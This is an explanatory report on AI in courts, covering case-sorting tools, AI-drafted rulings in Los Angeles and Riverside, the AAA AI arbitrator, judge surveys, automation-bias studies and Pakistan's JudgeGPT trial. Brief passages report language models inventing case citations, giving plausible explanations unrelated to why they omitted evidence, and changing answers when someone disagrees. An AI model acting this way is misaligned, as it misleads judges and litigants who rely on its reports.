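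Los Angeles may face a harder version of this problem. CalMatters reports that two supervising judges told colleagues the software could one day write tentative decisions on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. The drafts would either deny a petition or move it to the next stage. The court's chief executive denied any plan to do this. A spokesperson later said that the contract permits it but that the court has not started.

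Prisoners file these petitions themselves, and the court appoints a lawyer only if it finds merit in the case. A wrong summary would therefore do harm while the petitioner has no lawyer to spot the error. One judge who heard the presentation worried that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis."

### When the label decides the case

Whether sorting a case amounts to deciding it depends on how much of the outcome the label determines. In Brazil's supreme court, the label can determine almost all of it. The court receives many appeals about the same constitutional questions. It sorts these questions into numbered themes, and once it has ruled on a theme, lower courts apply the ruling to the other cases. Since 2018 the court and the University of Brasília have worked on a classifier called VICTOR, which identifies the documents in an appeal and suggests its themes. The court's president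 at the time said that VICTOR did in five seconds what took a member of staff 44 minutes.

*VICTOR* (Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of about 45,000 appeals and 4.6 million pages for training and testing software that classifies appeals. The court's experts expected theme classification to work better with only the most informative pages, but it worked better with all the pages. Since the experts misjudged which pages helped the software, they may struggle to explain to a party why his appeal got a certain label. If the label is a theme that the court has already decided against people like him, he has to show that his case is different, which he can do only if he knows about the label.

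German courts face a similar problem with mass claims. After Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had cheated on diesel emissions tests, thousands of car owners sued with nearly identical documents. The higher regional court in Stuttgart worked with IBM on a tool called OLGA, which groups appeals by details such as engine type so that judges can handle similar ones together. Ferrari and colleagues repeat IBM's claim that some court systems cut processing time by over 50%. IBM sells such systems, and its figure doesn't measure how often they put a case in the wrong group.

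A single detail can be enough to lose a case. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2020 that people who bought an affected Volkswagen after the company's public admission generally could not claim damages for intentional harm. Software that mistook the date of a repair for the date of purchase could group a good claim with hopeless ones. A judge who checks each file against its group will catch this error, but much of the time saved comes from not having to read every file from the beginning.

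In other systems the label has no legal effect but may still change how people read the file. From 2015 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used a streaming tool that rated visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality. Officers made all the decisions and gave red applications more scrutiny. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, challenged the tool in court as racially discriminatory. They also argued that refusals made a nationality look riskier, which led to more red ratings and more refusals. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a hearing, so no court ruled on these arguments.

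If officers refuse red applications more often, the color may have influenced them, or the tool may have accurately flagged the weaker applications. An agency could find out by hiding the color from officers in a random sample of cases. If the tool uses a numerical score, the agency could also compare cases just above and just below the cut-off. Those cases are almost the same, so if their outcomes differ sharply, the sorting caused the difference.

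### Who can object, and who waits

To contest a routing, a party has to know that it happened, know the reason, and reach someone who can change it. Most people will not know that it happened. A visa applicant sees the refusal but not the color the system assigned, and a builder whose case is in a slow queue sees only a late date. According to court officials cited by the Los Angeles Times, judges in Los Angeles do not have to disclose that they used the AI software for research or to draft a ruling. If courts take the same approach to sorting, individuals will rarely learn enough to object. In the UK, the challenge came from organizations that could look at the system as a whole.

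Cases at the back of the queue can also wait indefinitely. Suppose 12 simple cases and 10 complex ones arrive each week, and a judge can decide 20. If she always takes the simple ones first, she has time for only eight complex ones, and two join the backlog. After a year, 104 complex cases are waiting, while the court can truthfully report that most cases move quickly. A rule that moves any case to the front after, say, 90 days would spread the delay more fairly, but the backlog would still grow by two cases a week.

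*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) shows why extra staff may not prevent overload if AI lets people file more and longer documents. The total work is the number of filings multiplied by the time each one takes. If that total grows by 30% a year, doubling the judges' capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Sorting cases determines who waits but doesn't by itself reduce the work.

### Counting pages instead of judging content

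Naito's answer is to route filings by features that anyone can count. For court filings these are the length, the number of pieces of evidence and the number of legal provisions that the party invokes. The software divides each count by the median for past filings of the same kind, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results together. (Each feature can also have a weight, which a court would estimate from records of how long its reviews took.)

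Say the median small claim has 10 pages, five exhibits and two provisions, and the builder files 20 pages with 15 exhibits and one provision. His score is 2 × 3 × 1, or 6. No ratio can fall below 1, so citing only one provision doesn't lower his score. Without this floor, a party could offset an enormous filing by keeping another count very low. If the court's limit is 4, his claim goes to a slower path, where he has to spend his own time before it joins the queue. Naito gives supervised waiting at an office as an example of how he might spend it, but doesn't recommend it, partly because it would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away.

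The great advantage is that the builder can check the result without an expert. If the clerk counted 15 exhibits but there are only nine, the correct score is 2 × 1.8, or 3.6, and his case belongs in the ordinary queue. The court cannot reply that the software relied on something in his claim that he wouldn't understand. If a system instead read the content of his claim and labelled it "complex", he could not check the result this way.

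But page counts are a poor guide to difficulty. A two-page claim about whether a text message counts as writing may need an hour of a judge's thought, while 40 photographs of a roof may need five minutes. Naito describes the score as an untested stand-in for the time a review takes. The score isn't used to select cases for a machine to decide, and it would do that badly because short cases can be hard. A person without a lawyer may attach every message she has because she doesn't know which ones matter. A slow path for the builder's claim also benefits a homeowner who would rather pay later.

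Parties can also learn to beat the score, for example by using AI to compress a long argument into fewer pages without making it any easier to judge. In Naito's simulations, which rest on assumed numbers, combining the score with a limit on filings per person delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. The benefit mostly vanished if people learned to get around the score within about six years, and Naito thinks they might need only one or two. The limit on filings is more durable, but Naito concedes that it would be much harder to justify for a court than for a scientific journal, because access to a court is a right. Urgent matters would need a separate queue, which a court could define by the type of proceeding so that nobody has to assess the content.

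A court could combine the two approaches by using counts, which the party can check, for any step that slows a case down or reduces the procedure it gets. Software that reads the content would be allowed to move cases only toward a hearing or more of a judge's time. A mistake by that software would mostly waste judges' time, though everyone behind the promoted case would wait a little longer.

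## AI drafts that a judge reviews and signs

Once a case reaches a judge, software can draft a ruling for her to sign. She keeps the formal power to decide, but the software has usually made several choices before she reads anything.

### From uploaded filings to a signed order

In the builder's case the work could go like this:

1. A member of the court's staff uploads the contract, the invoice, the photographs, the text messages and both parties' statements.
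2. The software summarizes the facts. It either mentions the homeowner's "fine, do it" or leaves it out.
3. The software frames the question. "Did the parties agree to the extra work in writing?" favors the homeowner, while "May the homeowner keep the new beams without paying for them?" favors the builder.
4. The software looks for legal rules that answer the question it has framed.
5. The software drafts an order with an outcome. The message may or may not count as writing, and the leak may or may not be the builder's fault, so the order could be for $12,000, $10,500, $10,000 or $8,500.
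6. The judge reads the draft, edits it and signs.

Some judges decide for themselves what to ask the AI. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and an early user of AI, said that in an age discrimination case he would upload everything and ask the AI to identify statements that appear discriminatory (Wu, 2026, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*). That request would bring up evidence for the employee, but he would need to ask again to find the employer's lawful reasons.

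Judges who use Learned Hand, the software being tested in Los Angeles, point and click and don't have to write requests to the AI, according to Sud.ua's *Суд в США тестирует ИИ для подготовки судебных решений по гражданским делам*, which relays a report by the news site Decrypt. This protects judges from their own badly worded questions, but it lets the company decide much of how the questions are framed.

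Checking the draft's citations doesn't solve the problem either. The company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, told the Los Angeles Times that a process called Deep Verify checks every sentence of a generated order and links to the sources. That should help catch invented cases. But if the summary omits the text message, every sentence of an order for $8,500 could be accurate, and the judge could click on every link without learning that the message exists. She would have to read the file or hear from a party who knows what is missing.

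### Drafts written before and after the judge decides

Rodriguez told Wu that he sometimes has AI draft a ruling, but only after he has decided the case and only in areas of law he knows well. If he has decided on $10,500 and the draft has $8,500, he will notice.

When a draft proposes the outcome, the judge has much less to check it against. Christopher Patterson, the chief judge of a Florida trial court, described starting from a draft and adding facts, case law and findings. He also said that judges must not let the tool's judgment replace their own. He can do both if he decides the outcome before he opens the draft. Otherwise, the findings he adds will tend to support the outcome the draft proposes.

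How much time a court can save also depends on whether the judge decides before or after the software drafts the order. Suppose a judge needs 60 minutes to read the file and decide, and 40 minutes to write. If software writes the order after she decides, and she spends 10 minutes checking it, the case takes 70 minutes instead of 100. Even with better software, it would still take at least 60. But if the draft proposes the outcome, she can read it in 10 minutes and sign without reading the file. So if a court saves much more time than its judges used to spend writing, they are probably reading less too.

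Much of the work Learned Hand hopes to speed up is reading. Klapper, who used to work for a federal appeals court, told the Los Angeles Times that some cases had waited almost a year because he couldn't find the five hours he needed to read the motions.

Even a judge who decides first may already have seen a lot of AI's work. Rodriguez usually begins preparing for a hearing with a timeline that AI made from the filings, and he may ask AI for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. A judge who relied on the timeline alone would make her own decision, but from facts that AI selected. Rodriguez reduces this risk by also doing his own preparation.

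Writing an opinion also tests the decision. A judge who tries to explain why the text message doesn't count may find that her explanation fails, and change her mind. An AI draft removes much of that test, because language models can argue either side of a close case, as they did in the persuadability experiments. A fluent draft is therefore weak evidence that the outcome is right. A judge could ask for a draft for each side and compare their reasoning, but that would use up some of the time saved, and she might still favor the draft she read first.

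### The law clerk comparison

Courts often defend AI drafting by comparing the software to a law clerk, a lawyer who helps a judge with research and drafting. Rob Oftring Jr., the Los Angeles court's chief spokesman, told the Los Angeles Times that research attorneys and clerks have long given judges this kind of help without supplanting them. For the comparison to justify signing a machine's draft, three claims have to be true:

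- Judges may properly sign rulings that clerks have drafted.
- The software does the same work as a clerk.
- A judge can supervise the software as well as she supervises a clerk.

Courts have long accepted clerks' drafts, but Nathan Hochman, the district attorney (chief prosecutor) of Los Angeles County, argues that a clerk's proposed position greatly influences a judge who gets it before forming her own. If he is right, the comparison with clerks doesn't answer the worry that AI drafts will anchor judges, because clerks' proposals anchor them too. But it would be odd to forbid AI drafts for this reason alone while still letting clerks propose outcomes.

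Whether the software does a clerk's work depends on what the judge asks for. A clerk often writes a memo, which can give both sides' best points and admit doubt, such as "I think the message counts, but I couldn't find a case about texts." A draft order uses the court's voice and has to reach a result, so it tends to leave out such doubts. Software can also write memos, and a court worried about anchoring could ask for one without a recommendation.

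The quality of AI drafts also varies. A federal judge quoted in LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) said that a clerk had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI for one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the AI cited were fake. This is one anecdote about an unnamed tool, and software that draws on a legal database should do better. Still, a 2024 Stanford study that Wu cites found that such products made mistakes on 17% to 33% of queries. Their vendors say the products have improved a lot since then.

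The comparison between a language model and a law clerk is weakest on supervision. A judge picks her clerk, works with him for months and learns what he tends to miss. If he leaves a text message out of a draft, she can ask why, and he can tell her that he didn't see it or didn't think it mattered. A language model will also answer, but it may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with why the message is missing. Models can also change their answers because someone disagrees with them, so the judge learns little if the model changes its draft after she questions it.

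The software can also change without the judge's involvement. Learned Hand combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to CalMatters, and those companies replace their models often. A judge who has learned the tool's weaknesses this year may have to learn new ones next year. A clerk who wrongly believes that text messages never count as writing affects one judge's cases until the clerk leaves. The same mistake in the software could affect many more cases, since court systems in ten states use it, according to Klapper.

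Klapper reasonably replies that a court can test software in ways it can't test a clerk. It can run 500 old motions through the software, swap the parties' names and run them again. A clerk would remember the first round. But outsiders can't rely on this advantage until the company publishes its results.

Many judges also have no clerk. For an overworked judge who reads motions alone, the alternative to an AI draft may be a rushed ruling or a long wait, so the software could help her even if it is worse than a good clerk.

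The comparison works fairly well for drafts written after the judge has decided, because she can check them against her own decision. It works badly for drafts that propose the outcome, because she then relies on the software's selection of facts and can't check it in the ways she could check a person's.

### Los Angeles and Riverside

The Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing the AI tool Learned Hand in February 2026 with six civil judges and their research attorneys. The contract costs about $314,000 and runs into early 2027. CalMatters reports that the judges and attorneys mainly use the tool to do research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings. The motions include requests for *summary judgment*, which ask the judge to decide a case without a trial, and requests to approve class-action settlements. The tool can also imitate a judge's style from samples of her writing,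 which saves editing but may make a draft feel more like her own work than it is.

Court officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges must "review and edit the draft" before they adopt a tentative ruling, and that AI-assisted orders would go through an independent review before publication. The duty to edit is a poor measure of care, because a judge can meet it with a trivial change without reading anything, and a judge who reads the whole file may agree with every word and have nothing to edit.

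The duty to edit also weakens the courts' disclosure rule. Under the policies in Los Angeles and Riverside, a court must disclose its use of generative AI only if AI wrote the entire document. Because judges must edit every draft, that rule may never apply to their rulings. California's court rules only require judges to consider disclosure. Neither court would tell CalMatters whether the parties know that the tool is being tested on their cases.

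It isn't entirely clear whether the Los Angeles court uses the tool on live cases. The court told CalMatters that it tests the tool on motions judges have already decided and that real use is months or years away. But the contract allows live cases, and the duty to edit drafts before adopting them only makes sense for open cases.

A test on old motions can show whether the software agrees with the judge's ruling, and no litigant suffers if it doesn't. But it can't measure the effect that critics fear most, which is a draft's influence on a judge who is still undecided. One Los Angeles judge, speaking anonymously because court rules restrict contact with the press, told the Los Angeles Times that even a rejected draft becomes "your reference point". To measure that influence, the court would have to compare judges who see a draft first with judges who decide similar cases without one.

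Hochman accepts AI for repetitive work, such as summary judgment motions, which often cite the same cases and paragraphs. But he called using AI to generate rulings "problematic". He is most concerned about the part of the contract that covers criminal cases, which allows the court to use the tool on requests to exclude evidence from a trial and requests for relief after a conviction. A mistake in either could send the wrong person to prison or free someone who should be there.

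The court has not used the software in criminal cases. David Slayton, its chief executive, says the court won't use it outside the civil division until the court's leaders are comfortable. The court plans to evaluate the tool every quarter by the standards it applies to clerks and research attorneys: accurate research, sound analysis, neutral writing and reliable work. It didn't give CalMatters a minimum score for the tool. Samantha Jessner, a judge who is testing the tool and chairs the court's technology committee, said she learned only recently that its use could extend beyond civil cases. She thinks courts have a duty to explore whether AI has a place in their work. In *Keep humans on the bench* (2026), John Kralik, a retired judge of the same court, objects to the pilot and writes that he had thought there was more time before computers replaced judges and law clerks.

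Riverside County's court is running a much smaller trial under a $10,000 agreement. It has given seven civil and probate attorneys access to the tool, mainly to draft research memos for judges. They don't use it to draft tentative rulings, so judges aren't signing AI-drafted rulings. The attorney provides an extra check if they read the filings, but if they rely on the software's summary, the judge may get a memo that repeats the summary's omissions under a trusted colleague's name.

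In emails that CalMatters obtained, the Riverside court and the company discussed what to automate. Klapper suggested listing the motions "that generate the most pain". A court executive named disputes over the exchange of evidence and over attorneys' fees. For criminal cases, the court pointed to those with the largest paper records, such as challenges to death sentences. Summaries save the most time on files that large, but a judge is also least likely to notice an omission in them, and in a death penalty case an omission could lead to a wrongful execution.

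### The AI arbitrator for construction disputes

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which it launched in November 2025, lets the parties correct the machine's summary before a person decides.

According to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, the builder would pay $2,500 to cover the administrative fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The homeowner would have 10 business days to respond and would pay another $2,500 if she made a claim of her own. The parties would then file three rounds of documents at 10-day intervals. The software would summarize their claims, evidence and legal sources, and each party could correct the summary. The software would select a human arbitrator only after this step, and either party could reject that arbitrator.

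From there, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the software summarizes the key issues and the arbitrator edits the summaries. The software then analyzes the issues, and the arbitrator comments on the analysis. Finally, the software drafts an award for the arbitrator to revise and sign.

The parties' check is better than having a judge work alone with a summary. If the text message is missing, the builder will probably notice, because $2,000 depends on it. The parties also see a summary of the key issues, so they can object if the software has framed the question badly. But they never see the software's analysis of those issues or the draft award. A California litigant who gets a tentative ruling, by contrast, can argue against the proposed outcome at the hearing but may never see the summary behind it. A court or an arbitral body could show the parties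 both the summary and the proposed outcome.

According to the National Law Review, the association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards and refined it with help from arbitrators and construction lawyers. Those awards are more relevant examples than general legal text, but arbitration awards are usually confidential, so outsiders can't easily check what the system learned from them. Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* that if past awards consistently favored certain clauses or industry practices, the system may repeat the pattern. For example, if earlier arbitrators tended to accept builders' explanations for leaks, the homeowner could start at a disadvantage that neither she nor the arbitrator can see.

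Gorer also worries that arbitrators will come to review the machine's work instead of judging the dispute themselves. The steps between summary and draft help because the arbitrator has to engage with each issue before an award exists. How much they help depends on how closely the arbitrator reads the original documents, and Mondaq notes that the association had published no firm guidance on this. The fee may limit the time for that reading. If $1,500 of the builder's payment went to an arbitrator who charges $400 an hour, it would buy less than four hours. The association answers in *The AAA AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the human arbitrator remains responsible for the award.

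An arbitrator who relies too heavily on AI can also put the award at risk. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports a Canadian decision that set aside an award for this reason, and asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors.

The American Arbitration Association claims that its AI arbitrator resolves disputes 20–25% faster and cuts costs by 35–45%. Its fact sheet, *AI Arbitrator* (2025), attributes similar figures to "early testing". The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, so the figures can't come from completed cases. One reason for the delay was that both parties have to agree to use the system. The association's product page lists nine arbitrators and several industry prizes, but not the number of disputes the system has resolved.

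The estimates may still turn out to be right. About six weeks of the timetable goes to the parties' filings, which faster drafting can't shorten, so a modest gain in speed is plausible. But even accurate figures for time and cost wouldn't show how often arbitrators change the draft, or whether the awards are as good as those people write themselves.

### How many federal judges draft with AI

AI drafting was still rare among US federal judges at the end of 2025. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, including Rodriguez, the Texas judge, surveyed a random sample of 502 judges that December, and 112 answered. About 62% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% used one daily or weekly.

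| Use of AI in judicial work | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Summarizing text or audio | 7.3% |
| Preparing timelines | 5.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions or other filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions or other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The 1.8% who draft rulings or other filed documents with AI amounts to two judges, so the true share could be anywhere from a fraction of 1% to about 6%. The judges who answered may also differ from the 390 who didn't, and some may have been reluctant to admit to drafting with AI. Even so, using AI for research is far more common than using it for drafting. The survey did not include state judges, such as those in Los Angeles.

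The total also depends on how the question is worded. When asked what they use AI for, 51% of the judges surveyed said they don't use it in their work, although only 38% had said they never use any of the listed tools. Some judges may not count using an AI feature in a legal research database as using AI.

Judges may also sign AI-assisted text without knowing it. About 40% of the judges surveyed said that others in their chambers use AI for legal research, and several weren't sure what their staff do. LawNext reports that 20% formally forbid their staff to use AI, 18% discourage it, and 24% have no official policy. Some judges who allow AI for research forbid it for writing orders. But a clerk can paste an AI-written paragraph into a memo, and the judge can copy it into her ruling, believing a person wrote it.

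## How much a reviewing judge catches

Courts that use AI drafts answer most worries about machine error by pointing out that a judge has to approve every ruling. That protects the parties only if three premises hold:

1. The judge looks at whatever would reveal the error, which is often the file and not the draft.
2. She can tell that the draft is wrong.
3. Once she can tell, she departs from it.

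Suppose software gets 10 of every 100 drafts wrong. If the judge checks 80% of the drafts against the file, notices 60% of the mistakes in the drafts she checks, and corrects 90% of the mistakes she notices, she fixes 43% of the bad drafts, or about four. But she will probably also change some drafts that were right. If she makes four of those wrong, the court issues about ten wrong rulings, roughly as many as if she had signed every draft without reading it.

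### Whether the judge looks

Sometimes nobody checks the AI's work before a ruling is issued. In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases found errors that came from AI. Julien Neals's ruling in New Jersey contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi, which blocked a state law against diversity programs in public education, named people unconnected to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

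In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, which his chambers did not allow, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used an AI search tool called Perplexity. Both said the rulings had gone out before the usual checks.

These two incidents show that a judge's name on a ruling doesn't prove that anybody checked it, though they can't show how often this happens. The errors were fairly easy to find because the lawyers knew the case and could look up the quotations, but a missing text message is much harder to spot.

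People who get help from AI don't necessarily read less. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 students from nine US law schools three complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit). The students answered factual questions about each complaint and judged whether the plaintiff should win. They were randomly assigned a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of the text, both or neither.

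Students with highlighting alone finished in about 16 minutes on average, compared with 22 minutes for students without AI. Their answers were about as accurate, and they were just as likely to scroll to the end of the complaint. Summaries alone made no difference, and students who got both saved less time than those who got only highlighting.

This is encouraging about the first premise but doesn't test the second. The researchers used only complaints whose AI summaries two lawyers had both rated fit to publish, and just 58 of the 100 in their sample met that standard. The AI also didn't propose who should win. And the students had to consult the complaint to answer the questions, whereas no one tests a judge on the file before she signs.

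### Whether she can tell

A judge who opens the file may still read it with the draft's answer in mind. In one of the anchoring experiments that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled a low number chose about five. A draft order for $8,500 would probably influence a judge more, because, unlike a dice roll, it is supposed to be relevant to the right award.

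*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews research on automation bias, which distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when the judge doesn't look for a text message because the summary mentions none. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the judge has seen the message and still signs for $8,500. In the studies Green cites, the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

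Explanations may not help much. In some of these studies, people who got an explanation trusted the advice more even when it was wrong. That is a problem for draft rulings, which are mostly explanation.

Much of the broader evidence comes from outside law. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The losses came in tasks that required a decision, and results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse than the AI's own.

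If courts follow the same pattern, a judge's review is most useful while the software is worse than she is. As the software improves, her review could start to add errors. A court might not notice, since nobody has a list of correct answers for disputed invoices.

Two trials with doctors illustrate how a reviewer can gain too little from good advice or be misled by bad advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues let some doctors consult GPT-4 about written cases. Those doctors scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave AI advice on six cases to 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. For one group, they planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.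 That group scored 73%, compared with 85% for the other group. Diagnosing a written case is only loosely similar to judging, but a judge reviewing a draft could make either mistake.

### Whether she departs from the right proposals

Bail courts offer the best evidence on what judges do with a machine's proposal. The comparison with drafts is imperfect, because a risk score comes without a written ruling and takes little extra work to reject.

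*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, the scoring tool that misclassified more defendants than judges did. The tool uses a defendant's age, criminal history and other information to recommend either cash bail or release without payment. Across 1,891 cases, the researchers randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation. They also had the recommendations that the judge didn't see, so they could check how often the judge and the tool agreed anyway. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

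| The tool's recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Release without payment | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| All cases | 70% | 76% |

The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it, so 76% agreement after seeing it is weak evidence of deference. Seeing the recommendation changed few decisions and did not significantly change the share that were wrong.

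The judge improved on the tool, which recommended cash bail too often. But a judge who is simply more lenient would reject many of those recommendations without being able to tell which were wrong. When the researchers looked at overrides separately, they found no clear sign that seeing the score helped the judge reject the right recommendations. They used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method.

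In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most did no better than if they had picked the cases to override at random. Judges rejected 54% of its recommendations to detain but only 12% of its recommendations to release, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

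Angelova and colleagues report that the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. All the judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that they used it differently. The successful judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had other aggravating features. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. With 62 judges in the study, the successful group had only about six members, so these differences suggest what good review looks like but don't yet establish how to do it.

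Whether an override is a mistake also depends on what the judge is trying to achieve. Stevenson and Doleac studied a tool that Virginia introduced to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of prison. According to Nielsen and colleagues' summary, judges were more lenient with young defendants than the tool's advice implied and harsher with Black defendants, and overall imprisonment did not fall. In a simulation, always following the tool reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. Leniency toward young defendants can be deliberate, since many judges see youth as a reason for mercy even if it raises the risk of reoffending. Extra harshness toward Black defendants is much harder to defend. Results have been better elsewhere, such as in Travis County, Texas, where a risk tool led to more release without cash bail and did not widen racial gaps.

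The third premise can fail even when a judge has her own view, because agreeing and disagreeing with a recommendation may have different consequences for her. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not get an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the decisions changed even though the predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. Presumably, if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge would be blamed less if she had followed a recommendation to release him.

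Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. The judges had apparently become more cautious about their careers without getting better at spotting risk.

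A draft ruling also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. If an order takes 40 minutes to write, a judge who agrees with the draft can sign at once, while a judge who disagrees may spend most of that time writing her own. At six in the evening, with five files left, the extra work gives her a reason to be persuaded by the draft's figure of $8,500. A court can remove most of that work by letting her ask the software for an order with the outcome she has chosen.

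### The JudgeGPT experiment in Pakistan

The largest test of judges working with generative AI took place in Pakistan's trial courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, passes the ten best-matching extracts to the model, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

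The experiment involved 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and targeted training, which consisted of six 90-minute lectures with exercises on using the tool and checking its answers.
- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology.
- 182 judges got the general course and no access to JudgeGPT.

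After 40 weeks, judges with the targeted training had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for judges with the general course. The targeted training also led judges to use the tool more for summaries and for improving their own text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where the model is more likely to invent an answer.

The court records cover districts, not individual judges. The researchers therefore compared the share of each district's judges who were in the first class with targeted training, in March 2024, to the change in resolved cases by the end of that year. In the median district, where about 20% of judges were in that class, they estimate 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of an average district's total. Appeals fell slightly, by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases from an average of 19.

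These results are more informative about speed than about accuracy, and even the result on speed should be interpreted cautiously. Nobody knows which judges resolved the extra cases, or whether they used JudgeGPT in them. Judges also volunteered for the program, so districts with many participants may have been keener on reform in general, though Mehmood and colleagues found that districts with more and fewer participants looked similar beforehand. The effect is also surprisingly large. If the trained fifth of the judges produced the whole gain, each of them resolved almost a third more cases with a tool they prompted about five times a week. That is possible if the tool spared them their slowest work, but something else may have contributed.

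The appeal rate is weak evidence of accuracy, since about 98% of resolved cases had no appeal. A better-written ruling may also persuade the losing party not to appeal even when the ruling is wrong, and some appeals against the extra rulings may not have been filed until 2025. The fall in the appeal rate is also statistically weak, and was not significant after the strictest corrections for testing many outcomes. Reversals would be better evidence, but the researchers expect to wait several years for them.

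The researchers also compared rulings that the judges wrote before and after the courses. A language model, GPT-5-mini, chose the later ruling in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other. But this difference was also statistically weak, the judges had submitted the rulings themselves, and a language model may favor prose that another language model polished.

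Most importantly for the three premises, JudgeGPT mainly assisted the judges and rarely proposed outcomes. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked it to explain law or procedure. In about a fifth, they asked it to write, edit or format something they had already decided. In the remaining fifth, they left more of the substance to it, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an order with little direction. Those prompts come closest to draft-and-sign, but the figures on cases and appeals don't separate them from the rest.

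The targeted training may therefore have worked more by steering judges toward tasks with fewer errors than by making them better at catching errors. That is still a good reason to train judges, but it isn't evidence that a trained judge would notice that a draft she is reviewing leaves out a text message.

### The case against relying on review

Green uses findings like those on bail to argue against regulating government algorithms through human oversight. He surveyed 41 policies that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, and the others call for human discretion or for "meaningful" oversight. He objects that people cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse, because a promise of human review lets an agency adopt a tool it would otherwise have to fix or abandon.

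One of Green's examples is *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because he would have received the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that may only accompany sentences judges would have given anyway, and that a score meant to improve sentences has to change some of them. Courts that adopt AI drafts face the same dilemma when the drafts propose outcomes. If the drafts are supposed to spare judges from reading the whole file, they will influence some rulings.

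Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores, and in Virginia the risk tool's influence shrank over time. These findings count against the fear that judges will follow machines blindly, but they do little to counter Green's other claim, that judges' overrides are often harmful. Judges who don't rely too much on a tool can still ignore its good advice.

A better reply is that some reviewers do catch errors. Green himself cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes, and a tenth of the judges in the override study beat the algorithm. Reviewers often fail, but failure isn't inevitable, and it seems to depend on whether they have useful information that the machine lacks and know how to use it.

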